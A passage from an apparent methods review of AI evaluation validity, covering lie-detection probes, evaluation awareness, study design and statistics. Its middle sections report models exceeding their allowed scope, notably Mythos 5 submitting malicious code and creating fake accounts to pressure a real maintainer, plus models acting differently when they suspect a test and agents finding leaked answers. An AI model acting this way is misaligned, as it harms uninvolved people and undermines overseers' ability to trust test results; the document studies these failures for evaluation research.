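Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on false answers that Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except the one for the smallest model. The labels came from a judge model, and the researchers kept only answers that it rated as clearly false or clearly true, which made the test easier. Each model also gave both true and false answers to the same questions, so it may not have had a settled belief to contradict.

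*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on tool-using agents under pressure. The probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but not Gemini's beliefs or intentions.

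### Usefulness without a settled theory

A detector that catches sabotage is useful whatever deception turns out to be. Smith and colleagues accept this argument and recommend specifying observable behaviour that a detector should catch in current models. Cooney and colleagues call it the "weak hope" that a probe can help an investigation even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to deception specifically. The appropriate test of such a detector, as with monitors for image classifiers, is how much harm it helps to prevent and how many false alarms it raises.

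False alarms could still be a serious problem. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe has a recall of 40% and a false-positive rate of 2%. In 100,000 answers, the probe would catch 40 of the 100 lies and raise 1,998 false alarms. This performance might be acceptable if a more expensive monitor, or a person, checked every alarm.

The argument doesn't cover what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope" of being able to say with high confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. This is a claim about belief, so it requires labels for what the model believes. Even a perfect lie detector might not be enough, because an auditor who questioned the Bird Labs model as a free customer would get a true denial and learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers.

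## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use (2024–2026)

The Bird Labs model shows that a result can be correct for one group of customers and wrong for another. A similar problem arises when a model behaves differently because it infers that it is probably being tested.

People can also behave differently because they are being studied, which psychologists call reactivity. Its popular name, the Hawthorne effect, comes from a factory near Chicago where workers in the 1920s supposedly produced more whenever researchers changed anything, although later researchers have disputed that account. Two of the four threats to external validity that Campbell and Stanley listed in 1963 are of this kind. A test before a lesson can change how pupils respond to the lesson, and pupils who know they are in an experiment may respond differently from other pupils.

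For language models, the corresponding concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a company tests an old and a new model, and both behave much better when they suspect a test:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test runs in which it suspects a test | 2% | 80% |
| Harmful actions when it suspects a test | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful actions when it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
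| Harmful actions measured in the test | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful actions in use, if nothing there looks like a test | 10% | 10% |

If the company credits its safety training for the fall from 9.8% to 2.8%, its conclusion lacks internal validity, because the new model's suspicion caused the fall. A prediction that the rate will be 2.8% among customers would lack external validity, because the cue that improved the model's behaviour is missing there.

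Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's suspicion that it is being tested from its belief that its surroundings are simulated. A model that believes the people in a scenario are fictional may harm them more readily than it would harm real people.

### How researchers measure awareness

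The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 simulated hacking tasks that secretly tested whether it would respect limits. The model raised the possibility of such a test in its written reasoning in 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the purpose of the tasks was, 45% of its answers identified such a test. Asking about a purpose implies that there is one to guess, which can itself reveal the test, so the 45% may overstate how often the model had noticed the test while working.

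Reading the model's reasoning avoids that problem but misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. It also requires a rule for what counts as suspicion. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) used a language model to find explicit mentions of being tested. Noticing that a user was trying to get round the safety guidelines didn't count. The automatic labels agreed with a person's on 36 of 40 responses (kappa 0.80). This is good evidence that the grader applied the rule consistently, but it doesn't measure how much suspicion went unwritten. Written reasoning can also contradict itself. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often called an internet service real in one part of a run and simulated in another.

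Researchers can also examine the model's activations, for instance by training a linear probe to separate those on test prompts from those on ordinary prompts. But test prompts often share a layout, such as lettered answer options, so a probe may learn to detect the layout.

In Anthropic's safety audits, an investigator with tools for interpreting activations examines each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's sense of being tested appears to have shaped a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a writer using the name cheema points out that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such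 an estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results. The judge must also decide whether awareness shaped a choice, which is hard to establish from a transcript of a single run.

### Thirty-seven open models

If these methods all measured one ability, a model that scored high on one should score high on the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 37 open-weight models, most of them small.

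In the first experiment, the models classified 500 chat transcripts as tests or ordinary use. Twenty-four models did significantly better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more reliably than making it larger.

Much of this ability was sensitivity to format. Another set of prompts included test prompts and prompts from ordinary use, each in both the benchmark layout and a casual layout. On these prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost chance level. It correctly classified more than 90% of the test prompts in the benchmark layout, but almost none of the ordinary prompts in that layout.

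When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions, Gemma's accuracy at telling test-like from deployment-like questions fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe on its activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the model still represented the difference but had stopped expressing it. The probe may instead have detected the questions' subject matter, which the rewording was meant to preserve.

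They then correlated six measures across the models, and only one of the 15 correlations was significant. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests, so the study could easily have missed a modest relation. But the correlations between classifying transcripts and the two measures meant to depend less on format were negative (−0.18 and −0.11), which is hard to reconcile with a single underlying ability. A developer who reports one "awareness score" should therefore specify which measure produced it.

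Models that were better at recognising tests changed their answers less when the researchers reworded the context of harmful requests. This was the only significant correlation, and it was strong (−0.79). Nayan and colleagues treat it as central to what they call the "benchmark illusion", but such consistency seems reassuring. The correlation could also arise because well-trained models refuse nearly every harmful request, which leaves little room for context to change their answers. The correlation remained after an adjustment for model size, but that adjustment doesn't address this explanation.

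### Changing what the model is told

Researchers also manipulate awareness, because correlations can't establish whether it changes behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, both unchanged and with added sentences. Average compliance was 18.0% for the unchanged requests, 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real.

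Telling models that a grader was present and telling them that the situation was real lowered compliance by about the same amount. If models behaved well only when watched, one would expect the second statement to leave compliance unchanged or raise it. Both statements may make the model take the request more seriously, or any added sentence may have some effect. The researchers' control can't distinguish these explanations because it compared identical copies of harmless prompts. It shows that the testing software added almost no noise, but it doesn't measure the effect of an irrelevant extra sentence.

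The result also depended on the judge. Of 140 combinations of model and added context, 21 showed a significant effect when the judge was a language model, and one did when it was a keyword-matching rule.

In a separate experiment on one small DeepSeek model, the researchers presented 2,587 requests both as real and as hypothetical. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical framing, but compliance barely changed (11.2% to 11.4%). An increase in ambiguous answers made up almost all of the difference. Reporting only refusals would have made the model look considerably more dangerous in hypothetical cases.

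They also calculated the direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and pushed the activations along it at three layers. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, while pushing in random directions did not. The model became safer when pushed towards "deployment" and less safe when pushed towards "evaluation", which is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave more safely when they recognise a test.

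### The kind of test a model suspects

One explanation for such mixed results is that a model may be more likely to comply if it treats a request as a test of its skill, but more likely to refuse if it treats the request as a test of its principles.

Zhuang and Aranguri studied this in Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They used 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made the model mention tests most often, and sampled 500 responses to each:

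| Suspicion in the written reasoning | Responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of some unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The 37-point gap between suspected safety tests and suspected ability tests is only a correlation. A blatantly dangerous request might lead the model both to suspect a safety test and to refuse. The gap shrinks to 25 points when every request counts equally, regardless of how many responses of each kind it produced. It nearly disappears on one request for bomb-making instructions, where the model complied in 63% of responses that mentioned an ability test and 59% of those that mentioned a safety test.

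They therefore ran an experiment. For 52 of the requests, they took a response whose reasoning didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence of that reasoning with a sentence of their own, and let the model continue 50 times. Each inserted sentence began "Wait, the user might be testing":

| Rest of the sentence | Refused |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "me for capabilities" | 55.9% |
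| "me" | 58.7% |
| "me for safety" | 61.7% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

(One passage of the paper gives the direction of these effects the wrong way round. The refusal rates and the worked example both fit the table above.)

Since the requests and the earlier reasoning were the same in every row, the inserted words must have caused the differences. Zhuang and Aranguri emphasise the largest difference, 21.9 points between the first and last rows. But "my ability to refuse" mentions refusing, and may encourage it whatever the model concludes about a test. The comparison between "for capabilities" and "for safety" is better because neither phrase mentions refusing, and it shows a gap of 5.8 points. One of the five ability sentences also raised refusals compared with the plain "testing me".

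The model refused in 42.3% of the 52 original responses, so every inserted sentence seems to have made it more cautious. This effect can't be attributed to suspicion of being tested, because there was no comparison sentence that began with "Wait" but raised something other than a test.

The experiment shows that a suspicion can change the answer when researchers insert it. It is less clear whether suspicions that arise naturally do the same. Zhuang and Aranguri cut off the model's reasoning just before it mentioned a test and let it continue from there. In about two-thirds of the continuations, the model mentioned a test anyway, usually within a few sentences. The request and the earlier reasoning may already have determined both the suspicion and the answer.

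Some developers change a model's activations during safety tests to suppress its awareness of being tested, then report how much that awareness fell. This figure can mislead if the change also affects which kind of test the model suspects. Zhuang and Aranguri instead pushed Qwen3-32B towards awareness. Among responses that mentioned a test, the share that suspected a safety test fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, while the share that suspected an ability test rose from 28.9% to 57.0%.

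### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well models could hack into simulated networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

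During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". It may have attacked them because it mistook them for part of the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

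With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%).

Mythos 5 would therefore have done well on a safety test made of direct questions, although its actions contradicted that result. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

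The question may also have led Mythos 5 to recognise harm it hadn't considered while pursuing the task. In the runs where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. If Mythos 5 had overlooked the harm, the gap would be closer to carelessness than to lying, though the effect on the maintainer would be the same.

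The replay also casts doubt on treating a model's stated beliefs as the cause of its actions. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". Because the maintainer was real, they may have been less likely to notice bad reasons for the correct answer. But if they are right, the model's pursuit of the task produced its belief that it was in a simulation, and sorting runs by that belief wouldn't separate reckless models from honestly mistaken ones.

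### Why newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues next built 100 simulated hacking tasks, each of which began with a record of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked for the main reason models gave when they held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
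| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but that score is weaker evidence of how GPT-5.5 would behave in use. A model that stops because it can't create an account might go ahead where creating one is easy.

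Anthropic's models improved greatly after Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's separate investigation also found far less of this behaviour in newer models, and Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that training explains the improvement, because the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test.

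If Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, 60% of the time, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs to reach an overall rate of 0.3%. That is a high share, although it would include suspicions the model didn't write down. Training could easily account for some of the improvement, but nobody has measured how much. Any improvement that depends on suspicion could disappear when a customer's task doesn't look like a test.

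The result for GPT-6 Astra is also difficult to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt. The researchers point out that the attacks still broke its instructions. They left the model out of the replay of the original incident.

A model that believes it is in a simulation can still cause real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the test is simulated.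 Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since the suspicion may have caused it.

### When the stated purpose changes the work

A model's behaviour could also depend on the purpose of its work, whether or not it suspects a test. Suppose a laboratory gives a model the same coding tasks under two descriptions. The model completes 16% of the graded items when the prompt describes the work as capabilities research, but only 10% when it describes the work as safety research.

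Because the tasks are the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. The safety description might still be more confusing, which the laboratory could check by giving both versions to other models. If only one model showed a gap, the cause would probably lie in that model. The scores alone couldn't show whether it was reluctant to do the work or had learned to approach safety research differently.

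An ordinary coding benchmark would not reveal such a gap, because each task has only one description. A laboratory that chose this model for safety research because of its coding scores would overestimate how much work the model would get done.

### Differences between the test and the product

Tests can also fail to predict a model's behaviour in use when that behaviour doesn't depend on awareness or purpose, much as a driving network's results in a simulator may not carry over to a road. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

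Researchers usually send prompts to a model through a programming interface. A consumer product built on the same model may add the company's instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters that block some answers. If the model complies with 8% of harmful requests and a filter stops three-quarters of those answers, consumers receive harmful answers to 2% of those requests, while a business that uses the model without the filter receives them for 8%. "The model's compliance rate" could refer to either figure.

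Web search can raise or lower a model's score. Without search, a model may give outdated advice about a medicine recalled last week. With search, it might find the recall, but it might also repeat a false claim or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A score from a test without search therefore can't be treated as a cautious estimate for a product that has it.

Users also differ from testers. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of short conversations and 6% of long ones. A test in which 90% of conversations are short would give a rate of 1.5%, but if half of real conversations are long, the rate in use would be 3.5%. Researchers can correct for this if they know the mix in real use and the test includes some long conversations. Yu and colleagues tried to make a similar correction for the frequency of different requests.

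Similarly, the rates from the hacking studies apply only to narrow conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026 says the institute ran the original evaluation under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off. In the 100 simulated tasks, the model had already failed by ordinary means. Some tasks in the original evaluation were also faulty. XenoSpectrum reports that their instructions forbade the network route that the intended solution required, and that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with that fault. A customer might well give a model an impossible task by mistake, but these tests can't show how often that happens.

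### Realistic or controlled tests

In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 mistook a real person for part of the exercise. The replay couldn't reveal this mistake because in a simulation the same belief would have been correct. With only a simulation, researchers might have dismissed the attack as a reasonable move in a game.

It also exposed that person to an attack, which is a strong reason not to repeat it. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The researchers couldn't tell from the incident alone why Mythos 5 attacked. To find out whether correcting the model's belief would stop the attack, they had to return to the same point many times and change only the information the model received.

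Live tests are better for discovering unexpected failures and controlled tests are better for explaining them, but controlled tests are becoming harder to build. Statements that the results of actions were fabricated appeared in 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 89% of GPT-6 Astra's. If that trend continues, researchers will have to make simulations more convincing to get evidence as good as they had with earlier models.

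## Study designs that reduce these threats

Researchers can prevent many of these problems before they collect any data. Suppose the road-sign group wants to compare its two monitors again. The first time, A caught 70 of the classifier's 100 errors and B caught 60, but chance, tuning or the choice of images could have explained the difference. The group can now label 4,000 images, which should contain about 400 errors.

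### Planning the comparison

The group begins by writing down what it will claim and how it will test the claim:

| Decision | What the group writes down | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On the firm's ordinary routes, A raises the alarm on more of this classifier's errors than B, at the same false-positive rate | Calling A "safer" on the strength of an error count (construct) |
| Population of uses | Frames drawn at random from a year of driving, including night and snow | A result that holds only in daylight (external) |
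| Outcome | Alarm or no alarm on each misread sign, with stop signs also reported separately | Treating every error as equally dangerous (construct) |
| Labels | Two people label each sign without seeing the alarms | Labels that favour one monitor (internal) |
| Baselines | B, with as much tuning as A, and the highest class probability | Crediting A's design for extra effort (internal) |
| Thresholds | Chosen on separate images so that each monitor flags 5% of correct predictions | A lead that comes only from a looser threshold (internal) |
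| Analysis | One paired test that allows for related images | Chance and near-duplicates (conclusion) |

The labellers also need written rules for cases such as a sign half covered in snow. Anglin cites 74 pages of instructions for classifying teachers' questions, including ambiguous ones such as "What else?"

Some of these decisions conflict. Random frames from ordinary routes represent real use well, but they may contain too few misread stop signs to compare the monitors on the errors that matter most. Adding more frames with stop signs would solve that problem but make the sample less typical.

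The group can also test its method on comparisons where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where a sound method should find no difference, and includes cases with a known difference that it should detect. The road-sign group could retrain A twice with different random seeds and compare the two copies, then compare A with a deliberately weakened copy. If the group often finds a significant difference between the two retrained copies, an equally large gap between A and B is weak evidence about their designs.

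The same study sets equivalence bounds in advance by deciding the largest difference that would not matter. If the group chooses three percentage points and the whole confidence interval for the difference falls between -3 and +3 points, it can conclude that the monitors are about equally good. A non-significant result alone wouldn't justify that conclusion.

Preregistration means placing the study plan in a public, time-stamped register before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. If two monitors are equally good, 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. Comparing several monitors creates the same problem, since five monitors make ten pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for every comparison, including unreported ones. One of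 its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the smallest of ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that fails.

Preregistration gives less protection when the models and test data are already public, because a group could run the whole study first and then register the plan that worked. Labelling new images after registering the plan would prevent this. A registered plan can also commit researchers to a bad measure. If the labellers misunderstood their instructions, the group should change the instructions and report the change.

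### Paired results and related images

Both monitors see the same 400 errors, so the group can record what each did with every one:

| | B catches it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 200 | 80 |
| A misses it | 40 | 80 |

A catches 280 errors and B catches 240. McNemar's test uses only the 120 errors on which the monitors differ, because the others don't favour either monitor:

(80 − 40)² ÷ (80 + 40) = 13.3

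A value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level, and 13.3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. If the group had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from separate sets of images, the equivalent value would have been 8.8.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also recommends pairing when comparing two language models, since many of the same questions are usually hard for both. If the models' scores on individual questions have equal variance and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.) Pairing requires no extra runs, but developers often don't publish the results for individual questions that it depends on.

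McNemar's test also assumes that the 400 errors are independent. Suppose the group saved money by taking only 40 photographs (the seeds) and altering each in ten ways. If A beats B on one blurred copy of a photograph, it will probably do so on the others. If the intracluster correlation, which measures how alike the paired differences are within one seed, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The statistic then falls to roughly 13.3 ÷ 5.5 = 2.4, with a p-value of about 0.12, so the result is no longer significant.

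More variants per seed would hardly help. With 20 per seed and the same pattern of results, the group would have 800 errors, but the corrected statistic would rise only to about 2.5. With 200 seeds and two variants each, the statistic would be about 8.9 with the original 400 errors, so the money is better spent on new photographs. Random frames from a moving car need the same correction if several of them show the same sign.

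The correction can be large. Miller calculated the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average, for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The increase was only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, so researchers have to estimate the correction from their own data.

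One way is to resample whole clusters. The group draws 40 seeds at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the variants of each, and recalculates A's lead. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the lead varies. Another way is to use a mixed-effects model, which estimates a single correlation for all clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is only an approximation if some clusters are much more repetitive than others.

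### Crossed designs

Even a correct paired test covers only one classifier and one set of images. In a crossed design, every method meets every dataset, model and judge. The researchers can then work out how much of the variation comes from each. Suppose the road-sign group measures recall in two conditions:

| | Daylight | Snow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 62% | 58% | 60% |
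| Average | 68% | 54% | 61% |

A's average is one point above the overall mean of 61%, and B's is one point below. Daylight is seven points above the mean and snow seven below. Adding these two effects to the mean gives 69% for A in daylight, but the actual figure is 74%, five points higher. Every cell differs from its predicted value by five points, up or down, and this difference is the interaction between monitor and weather.

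Squaring the three effects gives 1, 49 and 25. The choice of monitor therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation, the weather for 65% and their interaction for 33%. A leads by 12 points in daylight and trails by eight in snow, so its average lead of two points is a poor summary of the table. If the group had tested A only in daylight and B only in snow, it couldn't have separated any of these effects. The group has only one measurement per cell, so it needs to repeat the measurements to distinguish the interaction from chance.

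Researchers in educational testing developed this approach as generalizability theory, originally for problems such as several teachers marking the same essays. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to language models whose answers are scored by other models. For a comparison of systems, the error variance is:

σ²(si)/n_i + σ²(sj)/n_j + σ²(sij)/(n_i × n_j) + σ²(e)/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

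Here s stands for systems, i for test items, j for judges and r for repeated runs, and each n is the number used. The first term arises because some systems do better on some items, and the second because some judges favour some systems. The third covers combinations of the two, and the last is random variation. Only the second term lacks n_i, so in this design it shrinks only with more judges, not with more test items.

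On MT-Bench, with answers rated from 0 to 5, Anand estimated that using a single judge would limit reliability to 0.60, however many questions the test had. A value of 1 would mean that all the variation in average scores came from real differences between systems, and 0.8 is the customary target. The limit depends on which judges are eligible, and it rose to 0.80 when Anand left out three judges, one of them deliberately weak. Asking judges to choose the better of two answers raised reliability much further, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Researchers can measure that bias by showing every pair in both orders.

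Repeated runs can also be misleading. The service Anand used stored its replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies of earlier ones. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand hadn't recorded an identifier for each reply.

A crossed study quickly becomes expensive because it tests every combination. Four methods, five datasets, five models and ten runs require 1,000 tests. A small pilot can show where extra spending would help most. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges assess 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreements between judges over particular responses for another 16.7%, and the wording of the judges' prompt for less than 0.5%.

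Messing projected that using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one wording and one judge. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the original cost. These projections are approximate because they rest on three judges and responses to only 36 prompts.

Researchers must also decide whether they want a conclusion about these three judges or about judges in general. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends treating the models as fixed if researchers care only about a specific set. This reduces the uncertainty, but the conclusion then doesn't extend to other judges. A crossed design can also weaken construct validity if researchers fill it with simple tests that are easy to run.

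### Randomised trials with people

Many claims about AI concern its users, such as the claim that it makes programmers faster. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't. A randomised trial assigns access to the AI by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 recommendations for such trials, based on the four kinds of validity and a fifth principle of transparency.

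Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. Suppose AI has no effect and half of the 100 people in each group would succeed. If 20 people who are failing leave the group without AI, its success rate rises to 62.5% (50 of 80), and AI seems to do harm. The guidelines therefore recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. If the researchers count the 20 leavers as failures, both groups have a success rate of 50%. This count is correct here because the leavers would have failed anyway, but researchers usually can't know that.

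People in the group without AI access may still use a chatbot at home or get a model-written template from a colleague. This makes the groups more alike and tends to hide an effect. Assigning whole teams to the same group prevents teammates from sharing AI output across groups, but teammates' results are related, so the analysis needs the same correction as the analysis of the altered photographs.

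The AI may change during the trial. Researchers can use one version throughout, at the risk of testing something obsolete, or allow updates and record who used which version when.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a preregistered trial with most of these precautions. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks that made up the main outcome (p = 0.759).

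The trial was too small to estimate precisely how AI affected such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Their statement that the models "did not substantially increase" completion fairly describes the counts but is too strong as a claim about the effect. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it is more useful for planning the next trial than for deciding whether AI helps.

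Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without. On one individual task, 68.8% of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of everyone assigned to work without it (p = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Excluding those 25 people made the difference statistically significant, but the AI may have influenced attendance, since it happens after assignment. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which cover a difference in only one direction and make significance easier to reach.

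Other threats were smaller. Four people in the group without AI admitted using it occasionally, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Two new models became available in August, shortly before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues also lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial, but before the analysts knew who was in which group.

All the participants had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety evaluations, mentions such training as a remedy when participants use AI less than researchers expect. The training suits a study of what people could achieve with AI, but it makes the participants less like ordinary untrained users.

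The trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time and tested models that newer ones had replaced by the time the results came out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should give up statistical power and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Description can reveal why people fail. In Hong's trial, for instance, the chat records showed that models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many people would have succeeded without AI, and a safety decision may depend on that number. Detailed description seems most useful in a pilot, where Hong and colleagues could also have learned how hard the tasks were.

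### Reading what an agent did

When an AI agent works alone, its score usually shows only whether it completed the task. The log also records its instructions, its actions, their results and the grader's decision. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) collects cases in which the log changed how the score should be interpreted. Some scores were too high because agents in hacking tests had found the answers in online blogs, or because coding agents had looked up a later version of the software that already contained the repair. Scores can also be too low. Researchers raised performance on one hacking test by 10% just by installing missing software.

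Their main case study concerns τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer while following an airline's rules. They tested 13 models and measured the share of tasks each model completed in all five attempts. After reading the logs, they judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty. Nine had official answers that broke the airline's rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

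Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability. Their averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks, and removing the half of a test on which agents score almost nothing will nearly double any average. The new average is a fairer summary of the sound tasks, but it doesn't show how the agents would have done on repaired versions of the excluded ones. The search for faults also began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the instructions for the automated judges covered only failed runs, so faults that let an agent pass wrongly could have gone unnoticed.

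GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but in the logs, simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the rules. An airline would want to know this before choosing between them.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict performance elsewhere, where a leaked answer won't be available. This is their reply to researchers who would object that only results matter and that finding a shortcut is itself a skill. They also accept that long logs take a lot of work to read and that automated readers make mistakes. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, but people agreed about only 23 of them. Careful human readers also disagreed about some tasks. An independent audit by Amazon researchers matched the manual verdicts on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa 0.64).

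Log analysis can weaken internal validity if readers know which system they are assessing, because they may look harder for excuses when a system they favour fails. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing the criteria in advance, hiding the system's name and reading a sample of successes as well as failures. The road-sign group could similarly inspect the photographs behind the 80 errors that only A caught. If most of them had a date stamp in the corner, A might be responding to the stamp.

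### Repeating a study

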